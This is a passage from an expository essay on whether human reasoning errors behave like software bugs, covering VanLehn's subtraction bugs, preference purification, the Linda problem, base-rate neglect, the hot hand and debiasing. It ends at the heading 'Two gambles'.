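Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about when a neighbour is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument.

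None of this is a reason to doubt that the woman wants her house to be safe. The assumption that people don't want burglars is about as secure as any we have. But anyone who calls her checking a fault relies on that assumption as well as on her behaviour.

### Assuming the goal to find the limitation

In practice, researchers who want to infer a person's limitations fix the goal in advance. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does this with simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. An agent can look into a room at the bottom of the T to see an object, and must then walk to whichever arm has the same object. At each step, it may forget what it saw. An agent with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right arm. With a 40% chance of forgetting, it looks for longer before setting off. At 70%, it turns back to look again, and with no memory at all it guesses without looking.

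A second program then estimates how forgetful an agent is from its moves. After 100 steps, its estimates were wrong by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program with the right assumptions can therefore measure a hidden limitation from behaviour alone. This program was given the rules of the maze, the agent's goal and the way the agent's memory faded. It also assumed that the agent made nearly the best choices it could, given what it remembered.

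The simulated agents met these conditions because Zhu and colleagues built them that way. A real person might go back because she likes looking at the ball, and the program would attribute this to a poor memory. That diagnosis would affect the help she gets. In a further simulation, an assistant learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful ones where to go. Someone who liked the ball would find the reminders tiresome. Zhu and colleagues accept that their model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents, but a better model would still need a goal to start from.

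### The rational agent in the faulty shell

Economists have the same difficulty when they judge which policies make people better off. They have traditionally relied on people's choices, but choices can change for trivial reasons. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would give it up for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose either a mug or money valued the mug at $3.12, even though both groups could go home with the same things. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

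Many behavioural economists treat such choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and they judge policies by that. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to recover that agent's preferences. This picture is close to the bug model, with a sound program at the centre and faults in whatever surrounds it. Infante and colleagues say that psychology gives no grounds for believing in the inner agent.

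"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses the example of Joe, who eats in a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about what cake does for his pleasure and what fruit does for his health. If this still doesn't settle which is better for him overall, he can give in to the same pull Joe feels towards the more prominent dish without breaking any rule of good reasoning. If that is right, an economist could remove every error from Joe's reasoning and still find that the layout of the counter decided his lunch.

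Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when several suppliers sell identical energy and a customer pays more than necessary because he misunderstands the tariffs. The options can be ranked by price regardless of how the customer feels, and it is safe to assume that he would rather pay less. But there is no similar ranking of cake and fruit that holds regardless of how the person choosing feels.

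Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. His example, as described in Beck's *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022), is someone who generally cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but sometimes has one anyway and immediately regrets it. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational. The evidence is her concern, knowledge and regret, all of which belong to the real person.

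Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* that regret also depends on the situation. Joe regrets the cake when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had found in the cafeteria that he'd brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self doesn't help, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked. This is a good reply to Hausman if Joe's regrets do go both ways, but Hausman would have the better case if Joe regretted the cake even while eating it and never regretted the fruit.

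### Consistent in which way?

Beck tries to save purification by defining a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her preferences were consistent. No part of her mind has to produce them. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to be consistent, and asks whether that is enough to save purification.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
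|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Medium | Close |
| B | Medium | Short | Far |
| C | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Suppose you compare three flats, A, B and C, two at a time on three counts, and prefer whichever wins on two of them. You could then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. An estate agent who charged a fee each time you changed your mind could make money from this circle indefinitely, so you have good reason to change your preferences. But reversing any one of the three would break the circle, and perhaps nothing you care about determines which one to reverse.

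Thoma finds the same gap in the Allais paradox. The first choice is between €250 million for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 89 pay €250 million, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain money in the first and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. If 100 tickets decide the prizes in both choices, 89 of them pay the same within each choice whichever option you take, and the other 11 offer the same options in both choices. Expected utility theory therefore requires the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Many people may have no settled attitude to risk that would decide between these two patterns.

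The fallacy in Thoma's title is to think that because people ought to have exact preferences, some exact preferences must really be theirs. She suspects that purifiers use their own values to supply the missing preferences, such as by assuming that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack. Beck would settle the question with other evidence about what is good for a person. Thoma allows that there may be good reasons to do this, but she thinks economists who do should admit that they are no longer simply deferring to the person's own judgement.

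One alternative she recommends is a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It ranks one option above another only when a person's choices between them agree across situations, and otherwise leaves them unranked. It sets aside choices people make when they cannot take in information properly or act on their intentions. The method would probably not rank Joe's lunch options, which seems right. The woman at the door is a harder case because she goes back every morning and, judged by her choices alone, prefers to do so. The method could count her extra trips as mistakes only if somebody first decided that anxiety, like a false belief, disqualifies a choice.

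## Whether people's errors behave like software bugs

A child who writes that 365 − 109 is 166 has made a mistake, whatever her preferences. The rules of arithmetic determine the right answer, and her teacher can safely assume that she was trying to find it. School sums therefore have a specification and a known goal, which a dieter's choice of lunch lacks. In the 1970s John Seely Brown's group began using such sums to test the bug model literally.

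### Wrong answers, digit by digit

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. He could add single digits, but in longer sums, whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried and forgot the other digit. One word problem asked for the total length of a family's trip if they had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go. He correctly chose to add the numbers, starting from the right. 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. 7 + 2 is 9. 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1 again, and 2 + 1 is 3. He got 3,191 miles instead of 4,803. His teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, working out that 8 × 6 is 48 and writing down the 4.

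Brown and colleagues concluded that children are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure. In 1978 Brown and Richard Burton used this idea to analyse the work of about 1,300 students. They wrote out the correct way to subtract as a set of rules, made small changes, such as deleting a rule, and looked for a changed version that gave the same answers as the child. Burton's program DEBUGGY later automated the search. VanLehn reports in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (1987) that researchers eventually catalogued 76 bugs in subtraction, and that a similar study found 68 in the addition of fractions.

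The child who answered 166 to 365 − 109 has a bug called Always-Borrow-Left. She can't take 9 from 5, so she borrows a ten, which turns the 5 into 15, and 15 − 9 is 6. She should take one from the neighbouring 6, but she takes it from the leftmost digit, so the 3 becomes a 2. Then 6 − 0 is 6 and 2 − 1 is 1. VanLehn found bugs in 375 students, and six of them had this one.

A diagnosis like this predicts what a particular person will do in more detail than most psychological theories do. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives the example of a child who, when borrowing across a zero, leaves out the step of changing it to a nine. The diagnosis predicts that she will answer 98 to 305 − 117 but get 315 − 117 right. If she makes no slips, her faulty procedure has to produce every digit of every answer on a test of about 20 sums.

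Many children's work didn't fit any such procedure, though. DEBUGGY sorted 1,147 subtraction tests like this:

| What DEBUGGY found | Tests |
|---|---|
| No errors | 112 |
| Slips only | 239 |
| One or more bugs | 375 |
| Errors it could not explain | 421 |

VanLehn thought that most of the unexplained tests had too many slips for a pattern to show. A few children seemed to have copied from a neighbour, and others to have given up halfway and used whatever method was quickest. By far the most common bug in the 375 tests, and the only one on 103 of them, was subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever was on top. But the 375 tests contained 134 different combinations of bugs, and 99 of these turned up only once. DEBUGGY could combine bugs but not invent them, so when a child did something new, the researchers added it to the list. Brown and VanLehn called their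 catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory", meaning that it lists errors without explaining why children make these and not others.

### Bugs that change during a test

A software bug stays until somebody changes the code, but children's subtraction bugs were much less durable. VanLehn went through 134 tests by third-grade pupils, who are about eight years old, by hand. He found 34 with the same bug or bugs throughout and another 14 on which the child switched from one bug to another. Without any teaching in the meantime, one child borrowed on three problems without taking the ten from anywhere, then borrowed correctly on two, then gave answers to seven that the bug Always-Borrow-Left accounts for.

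VanLehn called this bug migration. It was even more obvious from one day to the next. He had 67 pupils take two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no lessons on the subject between them. Stable bugs, with some slips, fully explained the errors of only three pupils. Another 12 had trouble at the same point in the procedure on both days but dealt with it differently, and 13 had trouble at some point on only one of the two days.

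His 1982 study gives higher figures, with stable bugs in 49% of third-graders, 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. But that study apparently counted a bug as stable if it lasted through one test, though a few children did keep the same bug for six months. The fall with age is what you would expect if most bugs belong to a stage of learning. Across the same three grades, the share of pupils with no bugs rose from 19% to 60%.

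### What a stuck child does

Brown and VanLehn had an explanation for bug migration before they had found any examples of it. Their repair theory starts with a child whose procedure is incomplete because she has forgotten part of it or hasn't yet learned it. Eventually she reaches a step she can't carry out, which they call an impasse. They observe that a student, "unlike a typical computer program, is not apt to just quit". Instead, she improvises something that gets her to the next step.

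Always-Borrow-Left shows how an impasse can arise. The textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing with two-column sums such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one along and the leftmost one. A careful child may learn both descriptions. When she first meets 365 − 109, no column fits both, and she is stuck. She has at least three ways out:

| What she does | Her answer |
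|---|---|
| Borrows from the leftmost column | 166 |
| Borrows from the next column | 256, which is right |
| Skips the step of taking the ten from another column | 266 |

The child who changed methods during the test used all three. Repair theory had predicted this kind of switching, and VanLehn's later tests found it, which is the best evidence for the theory. The switching is also why he insisted that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". A bug in the strict sense would give the same wrong result every time, so many of these children don't have one. They have a gap in their instructions, which may last for weeks, and their wrong answers depend on what they think of when they reach it.

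A teacher who corrects a child's habit of borrowing from the left is treating one of the child's improvisations, while a single three-column example might close the gap that led to it. VanLehn suggested that many bugs appear only because teachers test children on sums they haven't learned to do yet, and that such bugs may be signs of healthy learning. He thought the older idea of bad habits might still suit pupils who have bugs long after the lessons have ended. He explained these lasting bugs by proposing that children learn procedures by generalising from examples, including their own improvised answers. A child who borrows from the left a few times, and attends to what she did, may adopt it as a rule.

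An explanation that allows for improvising could fit almost any error. Brown and VanLehn therefore also required that their theory not produce bugs so absurd that experienced diagnosticians were sure no child would ever have them, such as taking the ten from the tens column even when borrowing for the hundreds. VanLehn then built a program called Sierra, which learned a procedure from the lessons in real textbooks and improvised when it got stuck. Of the 49 bugs it produced, 25 had been seen in children, 17 were believable but had never been seen, and seven were absurd. It missed 51 of the 76 known bugs. VanLehn also had to add many new bugs to DEBUGGY's list to describe Sierra's answers. When he ran the children's old tests through DEBUGGY again, it found six of the added bugs, which the human analysts had never thought of. VanLehn wrote that it would be foolish to call the theory wonderful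 on these figures. But the theory did predict errors that nobody had noticed, which a catalogue cannot do.

VanLehn had a further reason for making Sierra learn its procedures. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn (1985) points out that a theorist who writes a program to match someone's behaviour can adjust it very freely. A small change to the program can alter every prediction, and an equivalent program written for a quite different kind of machine would match the behaviour just as well. The match is therefore little evidence of how the mind works. Sierra's main input was a sequence of lessons that anybody can look up, which left VanLehn much less to adjust.

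### Finding the program behind a wrong answer

Cataloguing students' mistakes by hand was slow and had to start again for every new skill. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, replaced the handmade list with a program that searches for faulty ways of combining basic skills. They tested it on the work of about 300 students. Clear systematic mistakes appeared in 13% of the answers, and the program reproduced 86% of those.

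LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, extended the idea to problems for which nobody has been taught a procedure. They used answers that people had already given to the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a well-known test for machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid, cell by cell. LeGris and colleagues set aside wrong answers that were more likely to come from slips, which left errors by 1,387 people on 723 puzzles. For each error they did the following:

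1. They took a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. They gave a language model the program and the person's wrong answer, and had it propose several sets of small edits.
3. They ran every edited program and kept only those whose output matched the person's wrong grid exactly.

Editing the program reproduced 3,636 of 7,402 wrong answers, or 49.1%, with an average of 2.84 lines changed. Changing a single line is often not enough. The researchers also tried every possible one-line change on about half of the errors, more than 16 million changes in all, and reproduced only a quarter.

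In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that works for the first two examples but fails for the third. Such shortcuts were typical. On puzzles with handwritten solutions, the programs that reproduced people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs anyway, but when the researchers ran it on correct answers, the programs shrank by only 5.2%. Faulty programs that fitted only some of the examples most often fitted the first ones on the screen. LeGris and colleagues suspect that people test a rule against the examples in order and stop once it seems good enough, which would be consistent with resource rationality.

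With slips set aside, DEBUGGY explained 375 of the remaining 796 tests (47%), close to the new figure. The comparison is rough, because a bug had to account for a whole test, while each new program had to account for only one grid. A wrong grid can contain many cells, so an exact match is hard to get by luck. But no one checked whether a program fitted to one of a person's errors also predicts that person's next error, and this kind of prediction is what made the subtraction bugs so impressive.

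Another reason for caution is that half of the reproduced errors had at least two programs that fitted them, and the answer alone can't show which, if any, the person had in mind. Also, only 22.6% of the reproduced errors had programs that worked on even one of the examples the person had just seen. People may often settle for rules that fit none of the examples, but some of these programs may not be the rules people used. LeGris and colleagues say that their programs describe the final rule, not how anyone arrived at it.

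The same method reproduced between 51% and 63% of the errors of two language models. One of them has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. Its errors fitted simpler programs when it reasoned less, which supports the idea that simple rules come from limited effort. But a language model is a neural network, and nobody gave it a list of instructions in the researchers' programming language. If short programs match its mistakes too, a match with a person's mistake can't show that the person's brain contains such a list.

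### Errors that make a melody shorter

Programs can also produce errors without containing any fault. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, had people learn melodies online one note at a time, recall them, and say how new ones might continue. In their model, a learner searches for a short program that generates the tune, such as "start at D and go up three steps" for D, E, F, G. If the next notes don't fit, she can go back and revise the program, though only so far. The model chooses programs by minimising

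$$\text{notes wrong} + \beta \times \text{length of the program}$$

where β is larger the more it costs to store a long program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exact program for a tune has length 5, and a simpler one has length 2 but gets one note wrong. The learner keeps the program with the lower score, which is the number of wrong notes plus β times the program's length. If β is 1, the exact program scores 0 + 5 = 5 and the simpler one 1 + 2 = 3, so she keeps the simpler program and misremembers a note. If β is 0.25, the scores are 1.25 and 1.5, and she remembers the tune correctly. The wrong note in the first case is a sensible way to save memory that she may need for something else.

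A learner in this model also keeps a library of pieces that have been useful before. Reusing a piece takes little effort, so a tune that contains familiar pieces is easier to learn, and the order in which she hears the tunes affects which ones she finds easy later. People behaved much as the model predicted. Their recall errors made the melodies simpler, and they responded more slowly where the model placed the boundary between two pieces. A version with one library for the current tune and another for all tunes matched their choices better than four rivals, including one that only memorises chunks. But all five models store a tune as some kind of code, so the comparison couldn't show whether a model that doesn't use a code would have done better.

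### Arithmetic, puzzles and tunes

These successes all come from tasks with an exact structure. Written sums have steps that a teacher demonstrates, the puzzles have rules set by their designers, and melodies are full of repetition. In each task, researchers can also define the right answer precisely. VanLehn said he picked arithmetic because its procedures are virtually meaningless to most children, who treat them as arbitrary moves with symbols. He could therefore study a fairly complex skill without modelling everything else a child knows about the world.

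Most of the behaviour that people call buggy lacks these advantages. Nobody in this line of research has found a program for a craving, a quarrel or a bad night's gambling. To study the woman at her front door as VanLehn studied his pupils, a researcher would need a correct procedure for leaving home and about 20 departures to test her on. Even then, her behaviour, unlike the answer to 365 − 109, might depend on last week's burglary or on what her husband said at breakfast.

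Repair theory might explain her behaviour better than the catalogue of bugs. If her rule is to leave once she feels sure, and she doesn't feel sure, she has reached an impasse and may try the handle again because she can't think of anything else to do. This is only a guess, but it could be tested. If she is improvising, we would expect her to sometimes do something else, such as phone her husband or photograph the lock, whereas if she has something like a software bug, she would return to the handle every time.

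## Whether the best-known biases are faults, and whether they can be corrected

A child who gets a subtraction wrong has broken rules that she was trying to follow. Errors are harder to identify in experiments on adult judgement, because the psychologist chooses the rule and the participants may not know that it applies. Critics have disputed three of the most famous results for decades: those from the Linda problem, the rare-disease problem and studies of the hot hand in basketball.

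### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be the more probable one:

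$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Yet 89% of people with no statistical training ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) reports that 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school did the same. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how closely each statement resembled Linda. When they asked 88 other students about resemblance alone, 85% put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last, which is a reasonable order for resemblance.

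Perhaps people understood the question differently from how the experimenters meant it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" can also mean plausible or believable. The description of Linda would be almost irrelevant if the experimenter meant mathematical probability, and people usually assume that what they are told is relevant. Of 18 students in Munich given the problem, 15 broke the conjunction rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked all of them to explain the word "probability", as the problem used it, to someone with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical explanation at all. But the students explained the word after they had answered, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

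People break the conjunction rule much less often when they are asked for counts instead of probabilities. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked how many out of 100 people like Linda each statement would fit, and the share of people who broke the rule fell from 91% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman, who discovered this effect, think that counting helps people to see one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable". In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009) found significantly fewer violations when correct answers earned a small payment, and fewer still when people could discuss the problem in groups of three.

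Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the conjunction fallacy, though. Some critics suggest that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, cites a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements, so there was no contrast to prompt that reading. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller.

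Tversky and Kahneman also found the error with a question that doesn't mention probability. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in *-ing* they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with *n* as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter. Words ending in *-ing* are easier to think of. As in the framing experiment, each person saw only one question. The error is real, but it is most common when nothing prompts people to compare the two categories.

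### Rare diseases and percentages

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of 100 people contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that it contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read about Dick, who is able, motivated and well liked, which is no help in guessing his job. The median estimate that Dick was an engineer was 50% in both groups. When people had no description, they correctly gave 30% and 70%. So they knew how to use the base rate, the share of engineers in the set, but ignored it when they were given a useless description.

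Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, describe a more worrying case. In 1978 researchers told staff and senior students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people, then asked them the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Among 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 healthy people, so the answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Only 18% of the participants came close to that, and 45% said 95%.

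The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in counts. They told people that one American in 1,000 has the disease and that 50 out of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, then asked how many of those who test positive are ill. This time 76% got it right. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that our ancestors learned about risks from cases they had seen, such as three successful hunts out of 20, and never from percentages. The mind may therefore have a mechanism that judges probabilities correctly, but only when they are given as counts.

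The two versions behind the large jump from 18% to 76% differ in more than format. The new one adds that the test always detects the disease, explains that a lottery chose the people, and does part of the calculation for the reader. Cosmides and Tooby varied some of these features separately and found that asking for the answer as a count helped most, followed closely by giving the information in counts. That is good evidence that format matters, but it doesn't show that evolution is the reason, since counts also make the arithmetic easier.

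If Cosmides and Tooby are right, the mind handles counts better than percentages, much as a program that expects dates with the day first will misread American ones without warning. Whether that is a bug depends on whether the program was meant to read American dates. Either way, patients can be harmed when a doctor puts the chance of disease after a positive test at 95% instead of 2%. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have taught physicians a simple remedy, which is to convert the percentages into counts.

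### The hot hand

Most basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief with 26 players from Cornell University. Most took 100 shots each, from a distance at which the researchers expected them to make about half. On average they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion", and for three decades most of their colleagues agreed.

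The analysis contained a mistake that nobody noticed. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, explain it with a fair coin. Flip the coin three times and write down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Proportion of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
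| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In the six sequences with something to write down, the average proportion of heads is

$$\frac{0+0+0+1+\tfrac{1}{2}+1}{6} = \frac{5}{12}$$

The average is not the 1/2 that most people expect, even though the flips are independent and four of the eight in the middle column are heads. It counts each sequence once, so the two heads in HHH carry no more weight than the single tail in HTT.

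Gilovich and his colleagues had averaged players' percentages in the same way. On this measure, a player who makes half of 100 shots at random should do about eight percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players did about four points better. After correcting for each player's own record, Miller and Sanjurjo put the true gap at 13 points, roughly the difference between the median and the best NBA three-point shooter in 2015–16.

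Streak statistics can also suggest momentum where there is none. Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Streaks to Synergies*, report that NBA teams won 54.5% of the games they played straight after a win, and take this as a sign of momentum. The same figure would arise without momentum if half the teams won 65% of their games and the other half won 35%. Teams that had just won would then be mostly good teams, and they would win their next game 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. Bozhidarova and colleagues also compared each team's results with shuffled versions of them, and found that winning streaks of up to four games were about as common as chance predicts, and only longer ones were more common.

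The size of the hot hand remains uncertain. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalysed the Cornell data, allowing for the fact that some of the 26 players will look streaky by luck. Only one player still stood out, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. Ritzwoller and Romano think the experiments were too small to measure the effect well. Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) responded in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* by combining four shooting experiments and testing the same people again after six months, and still found a hot hand.

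The results differ in real games. *Hot Shots* (Lantis and Nesson, 2019) analysed about 516,000 free throws and two million shots from open play in the NBA. A player who had made his last free throw was about two percentage points more likely to make the next. In open play, after three successes in a row, the next shot was 0.6 percentage points less likely to go in. *The hot hand in the wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2022) estimated the difficulty of each shot and found that some players do get hot, but that the average player does worse than expected after a run of successes. *An evaluation of the hot-hand hypothesis in the NBA* (2025) reports a similar reversal after difficult shots.

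Players and opponents nevertheless act as if the hot hand were real. Lantis and Nesson found that after scoring, a player shoots again sooner and from further away, and the other side is more likely to call a time-out. The scoring player's team can expect 0.017 fewer points from its next shot. At 40 successful shots a game, that is less than a point, so if the belief is mistaken, it does the team little harm. Fans may well be right that the hot hand exists but wrong about how much it matters during a game. Nobody has yet measured their beliefs on the same scale as the shooting, so it has not been shown that they are biased.

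### How far the two sides disagree

The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop think most of the dispute over what these results show about human rationality comes from exaggeration. When Kahneman and Tversky are careful, they claim that people's judgements break the rules of probability on *many* problems, often because people rely on rules of thumb such as resemblance. Evolutionary psychologists, among whom the philosophers count Gigerenzer, claim when they are careful that people's judgements obey the rules on *many* problems, because selection shaped mechanisms for those problems. Both claims can be true. The disagreement starts when writers leave out words like "many", as when one described our species as "uniformly probability-blind" and Gigerenzer wrote that cognitive illusions "disappear".

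The best argument from Samuels and colleagues concerns the work with doctors. Gigerenzer can't say that converting percentages into counts improves people's reasoning unless something was wrong with it before.

Some of the disagreements are real. One is whether problems like the Harvard one have a single right answer, and another is whether "people judge by resemblance" is precise enough to count as an explanation. The deepest is about what a probability is. On the frequentist view, which Gigerenzer has used in this debate, probabilities are about how often something happens in a class of cases. "The probability that Linda is a bank teller" then has no meaning, and no answer can break the rules of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that in that case people should answer "Huh?", as they would if asked "Is Linda taller than?". Instead, people give numbers, and most of them go wrong in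 the same direction.

This settles much of the disagreement about how often people err, but not whether the rule behind an error is faulty. A good rule sometimes gives wrong answers, as Turing's machine that generalises from cases does. To tell whether judging by resemblance is a faulty rule, we would have to know how well it works across everything people use it for, and the Linda problem is a single case that psychologists designed to make it fail.

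### Training people and rearranging choices

If biases are faults in what people have learned, teaching should reduce them. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video about particular biases, including anchoring and judging by resemblance. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced each bias by at least 19% at both points. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered.

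That left open whether people would use the training when nobody was testing them for bias. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues studied 290 graduate students who were scheduled for the training at different times. All of them worked on a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that it was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted the case's initial hypothesis. This is encouraging, but it is one decision in a classroom, and the timetable rather than random assignment determined who was trained first.

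These courses reduce a bias by a quarter or a third, whereas a software patch normally removes a bug completely. Taking such a course therefore looks more like practising a skill than correcting a line of code.

The alternative is to leave people as they are and change how choices are presented. Economists call this a nudge, and a common example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, allowing for journals' tendency to publish successes and ignore failures, and estimated an effect of 0.04. If half of people would have made the encouraged choice anyway, an effect of 0.43 means about 21 more people in every hundred make it, and an effect of 0.04 means two more.

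Trials from outside academic journals suggest that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American organisations that design nudges for governments. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials from academic journals. But effects vary by type of nudge, and a pension default can have a much larger effect than a reworded letter.

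A successful nudge can't show that the mind has a fault, since changing the surroundings can help whether the mind is faulty or just poorly suited to them. Training is more informative, but only if researchers also check how it affects the rest of a person's judgement.

### Results that would favour each reading

| | Evidence of a fault | Evidence of a sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | People still rank the feminist bank teller higher when the wording is clear and money is at stake | The error goes away once people understand the question |
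| Base rates | Doctors who see percentages misjudge real patients | Doctors who have seen many cases judge patients well, and fail only on written problems |
| Hot hand | Players trust a streak more than the shooting justifies, and it costs their team points | Players' trust matches the size of the effect |
| Training | Errors fall and nothing else gets worse | Errors fall, but people become slower or less accurate where the old rule worked |

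The evidence on the Linda problem is divided, because clearer wording and paying participants remove much of the error but not all of it. The NBA figures are slightly stronger evidence for a fault than against one. On base rates, how doctors treat patients matters most, and a written problem can't show that.

The last row would be the most useful to fill in. Suppose a course taught people to distrust resemblance, and its graduates then did better on the Linda problem but worse at guessing from a stranger's manner whether he was angry. The course would have removed an error by weakening a rule people need, and the error would seem worth tolerating to keep the rule. If they did better on the Linda problem and just as well at judging strangers, it would be hard to see what benefit the error had brought.

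## Which models predict human choices best

In *We don't have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, the economist Jason Collins argues that a list of biases is not a good way to describe people. He compares behavioural economists to the Greek astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. To explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, the astronomers added epicycles, small circles that ride on larger ones, and later more corrections. Collins thinks behavioural economists similarly start with a perfectly rational person and add a correction each time real people do something else. Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases has more than 200 entries, which he calls "200 deviations from the wrong model".

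His practical complaint is that researchers can't use biases to predict decisions. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement might be loss averse, impatient, overconfident or afraid of regret. Some of these tendencies encourage saving and others discourage it, so a researcher can explain any decision after it is made but can't predict it. In a trial of 53 ways to get people to the gym more often, the forecasts of health experts and behavioural specialists were unrelated to the results.

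Collins wants a model that a human brain could run, that accounts for people's surroundings and aims for small errors, even if this means some bias. Gigerenzer, Lieder and Griffiths have been working towards a similar model. A rival to the list of biases should predict better, or equally well with fewer parts, and should predict in advance when each departure from rationality will appear. Being tidier is not enough, since astronomers got usable predictions from the untidy Earth-centred system for more than a thousand years.

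### Two gambles

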